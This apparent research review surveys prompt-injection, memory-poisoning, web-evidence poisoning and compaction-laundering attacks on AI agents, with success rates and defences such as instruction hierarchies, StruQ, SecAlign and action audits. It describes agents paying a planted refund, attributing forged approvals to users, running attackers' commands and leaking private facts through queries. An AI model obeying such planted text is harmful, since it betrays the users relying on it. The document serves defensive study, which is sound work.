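Repeating the user's request at every turn should help if the agent is losing track of it. On GPT-5.1, this cut the success rate of objective drifting from 73.7% to 31.0% but barely changed that of task injection, which went from 21.5% to 20.8%. Task injection presents the extra work as part of the user's request, so an agent that does the extra work hasn't forgotten the request. A classifier that checked the text returned by tools worked much better, cutting the success rate of task injection on Qwen-3 from 93.1% to 6.9%. Splitting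 the attack into pieces evidently didn't make each piece look harmless to the classifier.

### Checking each action against the whole session

A filter that reads one page at a time may miss an attack whose pieces only make sense together. In *Blocking at the Boundary*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) moved the check to just before the agent sends a message, changes a file or takes another action with lasting effects. They worked with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex on office and programming tasks.

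The first step was to build a collection of staged attacks. A set of models studied a recording of the agent doing a task normally, designed an attack to fit that task and ran it again with the attack text planted. In one example, an agent handling refunds read a planted note claiming that an earlier refund had never arrived. The agent checked the order, amount and payee against genuine records, believed the note and paid a further $3,612.59. It listed the payment in an otherwise complete report.

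After human review, the collection held 479 attacks, each paired with a normal run of the same task. Almost nine in ten took three or more steps, and in 81% the agent still completed the user's original deliverable. The researchers kept only attacks that worked, so the collection can't show how often attacks succeed. But they reported at least one success, as scored by an automated judge, for every one of the 320 tasks they tried on each agent. Claude Code was running Sonnet 5, the model with the lowest failure rate in Anthropic's September browser test. The attackers had far more help than a stranger on the web would have. They knew the task in detail, could learn from failed designs, and could plant text in the agent's files, memory and tool descriptions.

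The audit, called Path-Aligned Attribution, breaks a proposed action into parts, such as the payee, the amount and the decision to pay. For each part, a model searches the session for the source of the value and for whatever led the agent to use it. Ordinary code then confirms that the quoted passages exist. The audit blocks the action if text an outsider could have written materially changed it, the user's task did not justify the change, and the text either had no authority to steer the agent or conflicted with other evidence. In the refund case, the agent may take an amount from the note, but the note alone can't authorise a payment.

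Agents need untrusted text for legitimate work, so tracing an action to such text isn't enough reason to block it. Blocking every action that depended on untrusted text would have stopped between 84% and 100% of the harmless ones.

With Sonnet 5 as the auditor, the method caught 86% of the actions that advanced an attack, on both agents. It wrongly blocked 6% of other actions on Claude Code and 8% on Codex. ARGUS, the strongest rival with the same auditor, caught 44% to 47% and wrongly blocked 16% to 33%. The new method's results varied with the auditor. With GPT-5.5, it caught 89% and wrongly blocked 22% on Claude Code, but caught only 68% and wrongly blocked 14% on Codex.

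The audit's misses are especially relevant to research agents. In code review, the audit with Sonnet 5 caught 78% of attack actions on Claude Code and 71% on Codex, but with GPT-5.5 it caught only 33% on Codex. In 58% of the code-review misses, the audit misjudged whether the attacker's text had materially changed the action. In 35%, it failed to trace the attacker's influence to the action, typically because it didn't connect the agent's final message to a corrupted report the agent had already written. The audit can also miss steering text disguised as data if nothing else in the session contradicts it. For example, it could miss a false claim about a hotel that appears on only one page.

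With Sonnet 5, the audit would also have withheld the finished result in 8% to 14% of runs that contained no attack. All these figures come from replaying recorded sessions, so Liu, Han and colleagues haven't shown how agents would behave after a block. They also didn't test attacks aimed at the auditor, which has to read the attacker's text too.

### When hostile text enters the plan

A browsing agent may keep a list of the steps it intends to take, and software may store this plan separately from the pages. If the Lisbon agent adds a step because of a planted instruction, that step can stay in the plan after the agent leaves the page, where it looks like one the agent came up with itself.

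*Context manipulation attacks* (Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) tested how two browsing agents running GPT-4o respond to a corrupted plan. Agent-E has a separate planner, while Browser-Use works from a stored history of its steps. The attacks tried to make each agent send the user's name, address and date of birth to an outside site.

Without defences, planting text on web pages and altering the agent's stored context (its plan or history) both succeeded more than 80% of the time. The researchers then marked web content as data and added safety warnings to the agents' instructions. These measures stopped most attacks through web text, but altering the stored context still succeeded 46% of the time on Agent-E and 63% on Browser-Use. Overall, attacks on stored context were up to three times as successful as comparable prompt attacks.

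The most successful changes linked the user's task to the attacker's goal through an intermediate step. On Browser-Use, a linked instruction succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 19% for an unrelated one. In a separate test on Agent-E, altered plans changed the answers to opinion questions 94.7% of the time and to factual questions 18.7% of the time. A question like "Which hotel is best?" is closer to an opinion question.

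However, Patlan and colleagues edited the agent's stored plan or history directly. A real attacker could do this through badly protected storage or a malicious browser extension, but not with a web page alone. The results show how much an agent relies on its own plan, but not how often a web page can insert an instruction into it.

### When a summary replaces the page

Long sessions add another kind of stored text, the summary. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), when the context is nearly full, most popular agent software asks a model to summarise the work so far, discards the context and continues from the summary. This process, called compaction, removes a hostile page from the context, but the page's instruction may survive in the summary. The study also tried saving the old context to a file, which would let the agent still read the page's full text.

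Summaries can hide where a statement came from. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) looked at 29 prompts that agent software uses for compaction and found that most include instructions to list decisions and next steps. After compaction, the agent can't distinguish a plan the summarising model wrote from a fact the agent learned from its environment.

*Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) showed how an attacker can exploit this in coding agents. Before making a summary, some programs convert the conversation into a single string of plain text, with labels showing who produced each part. If a web page or file contains a convincing copy of the user's label, the summariser cannot tell that the text after it came from an outsider, so it records the attacker's words as the user's.

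Dabirsiaghi planted a forged approval in conversations for nine coding agents and ran each agent's real summarising code 15 times. Five agents converted the conversation to plain text, and their summaries attributed the forgery to the user in 87% to 100% of runs. The other four, including Codex and Gemini CLI, kept each message's source in a separate field that the attacker couldn't reach, and none of their summaries attributed the forgery to the user. The forged label was the main cause of false attribution, raising the rate from 6% to 87% in one of the vulnerable agents.

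Later summaries did not correct the error. Over five consecutive compactions, the same agent's summaries attributed the forged text to the user either every time or never. The original page was gone by then, so nothing remained to show that the text was forged. Agents also acted on forged instructions much as they did on real ones. When a summary falsely recorded that the user had declared a folder off limits, 92% of the agents' plans avoided it, compared with 98% when the user had really said so.

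A simple fix is for the software to keep each message's source in its own field, or to alter copied labels so that they no longer look genuine. A browsing agent that summarises in the vulnerable way would presumably have the same flaw, but Dabirsiaghi tested only coding agents. In one test, though, the forgery came through a troubleshooting page on the web, and the agent ran the attacker's command in one of three attempts.

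### How a fuller context can weaken an attack

The same study contains some of the best evidence that a longer context can make an attack less likely to succeed. The forged approval reached the summary at every length tested, up to about 908,000 tokens, but agents became less likely to act on it as the context grew. With contexts of about 2,400 and 26,000 tokens, the agent ran the attacker's command in all ten attempts. With about 112,000 and 263,000 tokens, it did so in four out of ten.

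Dabirsiaghi's explanation is that a short summary of a long session makes the approval less prominent, and the agent becomes more inclined to investigate before running anything. A real approval from the user lost influence at the same rate, working in five out of five attempts with the shorter context and two out of five with the longer one, so the agent hadn't detected the forgery. Dabirsiaghi also found that attackers could make the approval more prominent, for instance by repeating it just before the compaction.

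An agent's earlier suspicions can also survive compaction. In a live test of full coding sessions, the agent ran the attacker's harmless test program about half the time when the page contained a forged approval, and never when it didn't. In many of the failures, the agent had inspected the suspicious files and written down its concerns before compaction, so the summary included both those concerns and the forged approval. The agent never ran a planted command that would have stolen credentials, even when it believed the user had approved it.

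These tests measured whether the agent would run a downloaded program, an action that warrants suspicion. A false approval for a routine step, such as choosing one hotel over another, might lose less of its effect in a long session.

### Memory that lasts into later sessions

Some agents save notes about the user and reload them in later sessions. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) gives an example of the danger. A user asks an agent about a document that contains an unrelated rule, and the agent saves the rule to memory. Later, when the user may have forgotten the document, they ask for a new calendar event, and the agent follows the rule by inviting the attacker.

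*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides a memory poisoning attack into three stages. The agent must write the attacker's information to memory, retrieve it for a later request and then act on it. A high success rate at one stage can therefore hide failure at another.

In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), attackers got their text into memory 98% of the time on average, and the text influenced the agent 60% of the time. Only two memory systems, Mem0 and ExpeL, ever kept the text out, because they rewrite content before saving it and sometimes lose the planted instruction. *MemoryDojo* (2026) also found that Mem0 stored less of the planted text (60.75%) and suggests the same reason.

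The planted memory's relevance to the later request matters even more. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) followed attacks through all three stages. When the user's later request was related to the planted memory, the attack changed the model's answers 41.0% to 73.9% of the time and its actions 3.0% to 66.0% of the time, depending on the model. When the request was unrelated, the attack never succeeded more than 5% of the time, mainly because the memory system rarely retrieved the planted text. A false memory about a Lisbon hotel could therefore affect how the agent plans the user's next trip, but probably not how it prepares their tax return.

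The researchers also tried some of their attacks by hand on public chat services. ChatGPT running GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each saved the planted memory in 24 of 25 tests. Those tests checked only the first stage and used attacks that had already worked.

The way software loads memory changes the risk. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared two agents and found that Hermes was much more vulnerable than OpenClaw. Hermes saves to memory more freely. It also puts its stored memory into the model's standing instructions at the start of every session, so a planted note reaches the model even if it doesn't match the user's request.

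A model that resists injected tasks may still be vulnerable to poisoned memories. In AgentLAB, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never carried out an injected task, but in 38.8% of cases poisoned memories led it to do something it would normally refuse. The memories were false user preferences, which look less suspicious than commands on a web page.

Memory from earlier sessions doesn't reliably weaken an attack. *MemoryDojo* planted its attack text after several sessions had filled the agent's memory. This greatly reduced the attack's effect in a system called Letta, but three other systems remained highly vulnerable.

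Most of these studies tested chat assistants or agents with simulated tools, and their attackers often knew what the user would ask later. Someone who plants text on a public web page has to guess which visitors use an agent with memory and what they will ask it next. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) makes a similar objection to an earlier attack's reported success rate of more than 95% at storing its text, because that figure came largely from tests under idealised conditions.

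## What can hostile pages do to an agent that only reads and reports?

The user relies on a research agent's report, so an attacker who can change the report may not need the agent to do anything else. The agent also sends its search queries to outside services, and those queries can give away private information. Because the agent can only search, read and write, even a hostile page that fools it completely can't make it book a room or delete a file.

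### How a research agent works, and where a page gets in

Suppose a travel company asks an AI agent for a report on the best family hotels in Lisbon. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen et al., 2026) describes how such an agent works. It splits the request into smaller questions, such as price and noise, and writes search queries for each. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages, each with a short extract called a snippet. The agent fetches some of the pages, takes notes and compares their claims. It then searches again for whatever is still unclear, sometimes repeating this for dozens or hundreds of rounds, before writing a report with citations.

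A page can affect every one of these steps. An attacker can publish a page designed to rank highly, or edit one that already does, and the search snippet alone may carry the attacker's text to the agent. A user who checks the citation may find nothing wrong, because a site can show its planted text only to AI agents. When the agent compares sources, several planted pages can support each other. A page it reads early can change what it searches for next. A false claim that gets into the report appears with a citation, among many correct claims.

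Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of these risks. Only nine dealt with planning, and none carried out a complete poisoning attack on a commercial research product.

### False evidence contains no command

An attacker who wants the agent to rank a hotel first can plant false evidence instead of instructions, such as a claim that the hotel has soundproof rooms and won an award from a family travel magazine. This is misinformation rather than indirect prompt injection, but it can corrupt the report in the same way. The text contains no instructions for a detector to flag, and even a design that prevents page text from determining the agent's actions would pass the false claim along as data. The agent also can't ignore such text, because its job is to draw conclusions from the claims it finds on pages.

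*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from March 2026. A televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and published fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials for it across the web. Several chatbots then listed the tracker among their top recommendations.

### The pages agents keep returning to

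An attacker who plants false evidence usually doesn't know what the user will ask or which queries the agent will write. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) that this is less of an obstacle than one might expect. They tested three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, on 176 questions across 11 topics, such as antivirus software and cancelling an internet contract.

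Between 17% and 23% of the URLs the agents retrieved were on platforms where users write the content, most often Reddit. For each agent, at least ten of the 11 topics had a user-written page that it retrieved for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Triedman likens the design of these systems to ten people searching Google and reading the first ten results.

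To avoid posting anything false on the real web, the researchers intercepted the agents' search results and added text promoting a fictional product or business. In the main test, they added about 13 words to the snippet of the user-written page that the agent had retrieved most often for that topic. If the search engine didn't return the page, the agent never received the text.

| Agent | Runs that received the text | Reports naming the fictional entity, among those runs | Reports naming it, among all runs |
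|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

In one example, Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent Mexican restaurant near Austin and cited the altered Reddit page. Co-STORM cited the page every time it received the text. OmniThink was the most resistant, probably because it keeps only the three passages most similar to each section of its report.

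Adding text to three pages raised the overall rates to between 33% and 46%. The researchers also altered every page the agents retrieved from one subreddit, a Reddit community about a single subject. STORM then named the fictional entity in 51% of all its reports, and OmniThink named it in 20%.

A snippet is short, so 13 words make up a large part of it. In another test, the researchers gave the agents full Reddit threads and added about 130 words to the end of three of them. The added text was only 0.5% to 3.9% of what the agents retrieved, but they named the fictional entity in 30% to 53% of the runs that received the text, and in 18% to 31% of all runs. The paper's abstract describes the 30% to 53% as citation rates from poisoning an entire subreddit, but the detailed results show that they are mention rates from three threads. The citation rates were higher, at 55% to 100% of the runs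 that received the text.

Some false recommendations worked much better than others. When the agents received text about a fictional roadside assistance service, they named the service in 45% to 100% of reports. When the text was about a fictional cryptocurrency, they named the currency in 0% to 30% of reports. The researchers suspect that the models were more sceptical of an unknown investment.

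After an early draft of the paper appeared, moderators of a medical supplements forum recognised that people were already trying this kind of manipulation there and changed their rules. Zhang and colleagues then ran 460 questions about supplements through Co-STORM. Only 99 runs received the planted text, and 46 reports (10% of the total) named a compound that doesn't exist.

All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, and a current model might be harder to persuade. The researchers chose their target pages by watching the agents' searches on the same questions, so a real attacker would have to prepare in a similar way. But they always put the text at the end, where an agent is most likely to cut it off.

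Attacking OpenAI's or Google's research agents would have required publishing false text, so the researchers counted the agents' citations instead. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% (3 of 748) of those from OpenAI Deep Research. Gemini Deep Research may therefore be much more exposed to attacks through such pages, although a page can influence an agent that reads it but doesn't cite it.

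### Blocking or detecting the planted text

Zhang and colleagues tried several defences. The simplest was to block eight user-content platforms, which completely stops this attack on those sites. Co-STORM then read 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5 and didn't search for replacements. The average quality score that a language model gave its reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of how varied the sources were fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

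These losses are small, but the researchers still conclude that blocking lowers quality. They argue that the quality score mostly reflects how well the model writes and that neither measure fully captures the value of first-hand experience. A report on family hotels without guests' comments could be just as well written but less useful. Blocking a fixed list of platforms also leaves the agent exposed to every other site that strangers can edit.

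Automatic detection worked badly. The best of three methods scored 0.675 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Filters that look for unnatural text would discard genuine posts first, because the planted passages were more fluent. Checking the finished report was no better, because a poisoned report was more similar to its clean version than two clean reports on the same topic were to each other.

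A language model could instead screen retrieved pages for planted text. Screening only user-written pages would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11%, and screening all pages would increase it by 33% to 61%. The researchers calculated these increases but did not measure how much planted text the screening would catch.

### Does reading more sources protect the agent?

Under the exposure formula, every further page adds to the risk from planted instructions. But further pages arguably reduce the risk from false evidence, because true pages can outweigh a false one. If one page claims that a hotel is quiet and nine mention the tram outside, an agent that reads all ten should believe the nine.

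In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in three agent designs on 300 cases covering five kinds of risk, including misinformation and indirect prompt injection. In each case, they placed one unreliable page, written by a language model, among real search results. The highest attack success rate was 90.5%, for GPT-4.1-mini in a simple search workflow. Agents designed for deep research were more resistant. Hard-to-verify misinformation did the most damage, and reminding the agent to be careful gave only limited protection.

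*SafeSearch* showed the planted page only in the first round of searching, so an agent that kept searching saw only real results after that. This design made it easier for those results to dilute the planted page's influence.

Luo and colleagues found stronger support in their own experiment, in which agents had to choose the best of five fictional products. Three planted pages promoted the wrong product. The agents read at least one of those pages in every run and cited one in nearly every run. But they chose the wrong product in none of the 100 runs with many honest pages on the subject, and in 6% of runs with few.

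This protection depends on later searches finding different pages, and often they don't. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), a study of more than 14 million real search requests by agents, found that the results of consecutive queries overlapped by about 7% when an agent explored a new direction and about 78% when it repeated a query with slightly different wording. In the kind of session most prone to repetition, such repeats made up about a third of the agent's moves.

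Dilution also fails if the attacker can keep placing pages in the agent's search results. Suppose each search returns five pages. If only one page in the first search is planted, it makes up a fifth of what the agent has seen after that search and a fiftieth after ten. If the attacker controls one result in every search, the share stays at a fifth however long the agent continues.

An attack called Breadcrumbing adds one controlled result to every query and coordinates the planted pages so that they support each other. When the agent checks a suspicious claim, it finds another planted page that confirms it. Luo and colleagues report that a single planted page was often diluted, whereas the coordinated attack succeeded significantly more often. They conclude that researchers should measure an attacker's strength by the number of results controlled per round, not by the total. However, Breadcrumbing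 requires unusual access, such as control of an advertising slot, a search tool or the connection to a search service. An attacker who can only publish web pages would need one to rank well for every query.

### When the planted pages agree

In September 2026, Bi and colleagues tested whether false evidence becomes more persuasive as it appears better supported. They combined 72,039 real web pages with 770 planted pages that promoted fictional brands, and made three versions of the planted pages. The simplest version contained an unsupported claim in something like a forum post. The second included the claim in a natural-looking guide or review. In the most elaborate, ratings, certificates, reports and user feedback seemed to confirm the claim. All three versions used the same claim and the same number of planted pages, and none of the pages contained instructions to the agent.

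Ten models each answered 120 shopping questions per version, with up to ten rounds of searching and opening pages. The table shows how often an agent that encountered a fictional brand then recommended it, even weakly. The last column is for agents that received a prompt warning them about manipulated evidence.

| Model | Bare claim | Natural context | Apparent confirmation | Apparent confirmation, with warning |
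|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% | 42.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59.7% | 59.3% | 69.4% | 60.3% |
| Average of all ten models | 43.4% | 48.0% | 51.0% | 38.8% |

On average, apparent confirmation made the agents easier to fool, though Kimi-K3 did slightly better against the elaborate pages than against the bare claim.

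The warning made agents check more. They found new independent evidence about the brand in about 17% of runs with the warning, compared with about 2% without it. The 17% rate was the same for all three versions of the planted pages, so less checking doesn't explain why the elaborate pages fooled agents more often. Agents seem to have changed their minds less often after checking the elaborate pages, but only 23 of the runs with a warning show an agent accepting a fictional brand and then finding independent evidence, too few to be confident about this. The warning also made all ten models' answers somewhat less useful and increased their token use by about a quarter.

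In tests of two models by Bi and colleagues, agents that could keep searching recommended fictional brands less often than agents that received the top pages from one search, but they were not reliably better at recognising why the planted evidence was untrustworthy. Letting the same two models reason before acting reduced the rate of fictional-brand recommendations from 47.8% to 38.1% for Kimi-K3 and from 50.3% to 34.2% for Qwen3.8-27B.

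An agent that counts sources needs to know whether they are independent, because ten pages that copy one press release provide about as much evidence as the press release alone. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) includes an attack on this kind of counting, in which several sources only appear to have reached the same conclusion separately.

### Changing what the agent looks for

A planted page can also affect a report by changing the research plan. *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies documents that steer an agent's later subtasks, so that the contamination spreads through the research and into the report. *KidnapRAG* (2026) divides the attack among three kinds of document. One appears in the agent's first search, another leads it to rewrite its query, and the last supplies false evidence that the new query finds. The page with the false evidence only has to match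 a query that the agent writes later, not the user's question.

Luo and colleagues tested a subtler method that they call agenda seeding. The attacker publishes a buying guide that agrees with mainstream opinion but adds that most reviews overlook one important measure. For portable power stations, the measure was an invented index of electrical stability. The guide doesn't mention the attacker's product. Two other planted pages report that the product scores far better on this measure than its competitors.

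The researchers compared this with direct promotion in a simulated web covering 20 product categories. They promoted a product that was actually the third best of five. Each attack used three pages. The table shows how often the agent made that product its top choice, with 100 runs per cell.

| Attack | Many honest pages | Few honest pages |
|---|---|---|
| Direct promotion | 0% | 6% |
| Direct promotion with a planted instruction | 5% | 1% |
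| Agenda seeding | 16% | 28% |

Without an attack, the agents chose the best product every time. Direct promotion mostly failed because the honest pages contradicted it. No honest page contradicted the invented measure, so having many honest pages gave much less protection against it. The agent then searched for the measure in 72% of runs with many honest pages and 88% of runs with few.

More searching may even have helped the attacker. When two of the models could run only one round of searches, the success rate fell from 12.5% to 6.2%, although this difference could be due to chance. With few honest pages, agenda seeding succeeded 47.5% of the time on Qwen3.8-Flash but only 7.5% on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. All of DeepSeek's reports mentioned the invented measure, but it rarely determined the ranking.

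Luo and colleagues then tried four defences on these two models, for which agenda seeding had succeeded 20.0% of the time overall.

- A detector of planted instructions caught every page that contained one, but it flagged none of the agenda-seeding pages, so the success rate did not change.
- Discarding follow-up queries that strayed from the user's question reduced searches for the invented measure, but the success rate was still 20.0%. Those queries were often close to the original question, and agents often found the planted pages in their first search anyway.
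- Asking the agent to cross-check its sources reduced the success rate to 8.8%. It also made the agent more hesitant, and with no attack present it chose the best product only 86.2% of the time, down from 100%.
- Marking evidence that the agent had found only by following up one site's idea reduced the success rate to 15.0% at no cost to accuracy. When the attacker mentioned the measure on a second site, the defence made almost no difference.

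The simulated web had at most 18 honest pages per category, a basic search engine and an agent that searched for three rounds. The attack's success rates therefore don't apply to commercial products, but the experiment does show that agenda seeding can work and why some defences miss it.

### What the searches reveal

Some research agents read a company's private documents as well as the web. Luo and colleagues describe a demonstration in which hidden text on a website made such an agent look up sensitive company data and send it to the attacker's server. An agent can also reveal private facts when no page is hostile, because whoever runs the search service sees its queries.

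In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) measured leaks of private information through an agent's web searches, using 1,001 research tasks. Most tasks required the agent to find a fact in a company's files and use it to search the web. In one example, the agent first searches for a grocery chain's growth in online traffic in 2020. It finds the answer, 15%, in a private document and uses that number in a search on another subject. Neither search alone reveals that the chain's traffic grew by 15%, but someone who sees both can work it out. The researchers call this the mosaic effect.

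To simulate the observer, the researchers gave a second language model every web query in order, but not the private files or the agent's answers, and had it infer facts about the company. They counted a leak if any inference fully or partly matched a private fact. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, 34.0% of runs leaked.

Training the model only to solve the tasks increased its success from 48.7% to 59.3%, but also raised leaks to 51.8%, partly because the model searched more. Asking the untrained model to protect private information left leaks at 25.5%. Training that also penalised queries that revealed private information reduced leaks to 6.5%, and the model still solved 58.1% of the tasks. It named the company in 16.8% of its queries, down from 42.9% before training, and was much less likely to include a percentage.

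A more capable observer finds more leaks. When Claude Opus 4.7 was the observer for 100 of the tasks, it found leaks in 52.0% of the original model's runs and 14.3% of the privacy-trained model's. Removing every name from the queries before they were sent reduced the privacy-trained model's leak rate to 1.1% with the original observer, but the model then solved only 52.6% of the tasks.

Gurung and colleagues designed the tasks to tempt agents into revealing private facts, and their observer saw all the queries for one task. An observer who saw only some of the queries, or saw them mixed with other users' searches, would probably learn less.

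## How far does training a model to rank its instructions help?

In the Lisbon example, the user asks for a fair comparison of hotels, but a planted review contains an instruction to recommend one of them. Since 2024, developers have trained models to follow the user in such cases by ranking the sources of instructions, marking off untrusted text, and rewarding models for ignoring attacks.

### The 2024 instruction hierarchy

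Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI proposed the ranking in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. The developer's system message has the highest privilege, followed by the user's messages, the model's own outputs and, last, tool output, which includes web pages.

The researchers divided lower-ranked instructions into aligned and misaligned ones. An aligned instruction fits the goals of the higher-ranked instructions, as when the user of a car sales bot asks it to speak Spanish. A misaligned instruction either opposes those goals or is unrelated to them. The model should follow aligned instructions and ignore misaligned ones, refusing only if it has no other way to proceed.

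To make aligned examples, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed them at different ranks. They trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the system message. For misaligned examples, they usually trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

The browsing examples came from a second model, which wrote injections into search results. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its injections confused the first model. They then trained the first model to answer as if the injected text were absent. They treated every instruction found on a web page as misaligned.

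Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank its instructions and compared it with a version trained without the hierarchy examples. Resistance improved on all the main tests, by up to 63% for attempts to extract the system message. It also improved by up to 34% on attacks left out of the training, including injections through tools other than the browser. Training worked far better than describing the ranking in the system message. The results are dated, since OpenAI has replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo many times. The researchers also expected powerful attacks to get through.

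### OpenAI's ranking in 2026

OpenAI has since added a rank for developers who build on its models, and its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, includes this rank. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the resulting order as system, developer, user, tool, and treat tool output as untrusted. They also define what the ranking requires. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let *C*ᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions at rank *i*, counting down from the top. Then

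*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if some response is in both sets, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

If the user forbids any booking and the planted review contains an instruction to make one, no response can satisfy both, so the formula discards the review's instruction. But suppose the review's instruction is instead to add a link at the end of the agent's comparison. The user never forbade links, so one response can satisfy both instructions, and the formula taken literally would have the agent add the link. Wallace and colleagues would class that instruction as misaligned because it has nothing to do with the user's request. A rule for settling conflicts therefore isn't enough for web pages, because the model also has to treat instructions there as untrusted when they don't conflict with the user's.

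*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the instruction ranking to five levels and penalizes more serious violations more heavily during training, with the heaviest penalties for violations at the top level.

### StruQ: reserved delimiters

A simpler approach has only two ranks, instructions and data. In *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), the application supplies the two separately, and a small program joins them with delimiters made from reserved tokens. The program also deletes any copy of these delimiters from the data, repeating the search until none is left, so a web page can't include a real one.

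The delimiters have no effect until the model learns what they mean. Chen and colleagues left about half of the training examples unchanged. In another quarter, they added an unrelated instruction to the data. In the rest, they also put a forged answer and imitation delimiters before the added instruction, to suggest that the original task was finished. The correct output always answered the original instruction.

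After training, two small open models, Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, fell for handwritten attacks at most 2% of the time, with little or no loss in the quality of their ordinary answers. Computer-optimised attacks succeeded much more often. When another language model kept rewriting the injection, it succeeded 9% of the time on Llama and 36% on Mistral. An attack that used the target model's gradients, which show how each change to the text would affect the output, succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral.

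About two-thirds of the rewritten injections were closely related to the user's task, whereas the training had used unrelated instructions. Agents in the shopping tests described earlier were also vulnerable to injections related to the user's task.

### SecAlign: training a preference

StruQ's training minimises −log *p*(*y*⁺ | *x*), where *x* is the attacked input and *y*⁺ is the answer to the user's instruction. This makes *y*⁺ more likely without directly making the model less likely to follow the injected instruction. A language model can produce so many different responses that raising the probability of one may barely affect another.

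Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, therefore trained on both answers at once. Their loss function, which the training tries to make as small as possible, is

*L* = −log σ( β log [π(*y*⁺ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)] )

- *x* is the input, including the injected instruction.
- *y*⁺ is the answer to the user's instruction, and *y*⁻ is the answer to the injected one.
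- π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives answer *y* to input *x*.
- π₀(*y* | *x*) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before this training.
- β, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. A larger β keeps it closer.
- σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm.

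At the start of training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both fractions are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.69. If training doesn't change the probability of the right answer but makes the wrong one about 22,000 times less likely, the second logarithm is −10 and the loss falls to 0.31. This technique is called direct preference optimisation, and developers also use it to train models on human preferences.

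SecAlign needs no human judges to rank answers. It takes an ordinary training example and inserts the instruction from another example into its data. The known answer to the original instruction becomes the preferred answer, *y*⁺, and the known answer to the inserted instruction becomes the rejected one, *y*⁻. In tests on Llama and Mistral models, no hand-written attack succeeded, and the strongest optimised attack succeeded at most 8% of the time on the two versions already trained to follow instructions.

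### What later attacks did

In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) attacked the same two models with a new optimisation method. The table compares the new attack's success rates with those of the strongest optimised attacks in the original tests.

| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign | SecAlign, 2025 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% | 75% |
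| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% | 57% |

Pandya and colleagues had the models' weights, knew the entire context, and allowed their attacks slightly more optimised text than the original tests did. A stranger writing a hotel review would not know the context and could get the weights only if the model was open, but later attacks succeeded without the weights.

*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) introduced a successor to SecAlign that keeps the loss function but trains on the model's own answers and randomly places the injection at the beginning or end of the data. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) used this method to train Qwen3.6-27B, a recent open model. A basic adaptive attack succeeded only 5.5% of the time. They then trained an attacker model to beat the defended model, and it succeeded within ten attempts in 94.0% of cases, compared with 97.9% against the undefended model.

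The protection also weakens on unfamiliar material. In *LocalAlign* (2026), attacks on Meta-SecAlign succeeded 2.4% of the time on data similar to its training examples, but 44% on HotpotQA and 45% on Qasper, two question-answering datasets. Answering their questions requires reading several passages or a research paper, which is close to what a research agent does. Meta-SecAlign also failed on the long documents in LongPIBench.

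### Repairs to the training

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to π₀, the frozen copy of the model in SecAlign's loss. This copy has no defence, so it tends to follow instructions injected into its input. The loss keeps the trained model close to this copy, which preserves some of the behaviour that training should remove.

SecPO gives the frozen copy the same input without the injection. In the formula, π₀(*y* | *x*) becomes π₀(*y* | *x*′), where *x*′ is the clean input. This is possible because the researchers inserted the injections themselves and still have the clean inputs.

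The researchers also trained on stronger attacks. For each example, an attacker model had 240 attempts to beat the current version of the model, and they trained on its best attempt. They generated these attacks against a small Llama model, then reused them to train the much larger Qwen3.6-27B. The table shows the results on Qwen.

| Test | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
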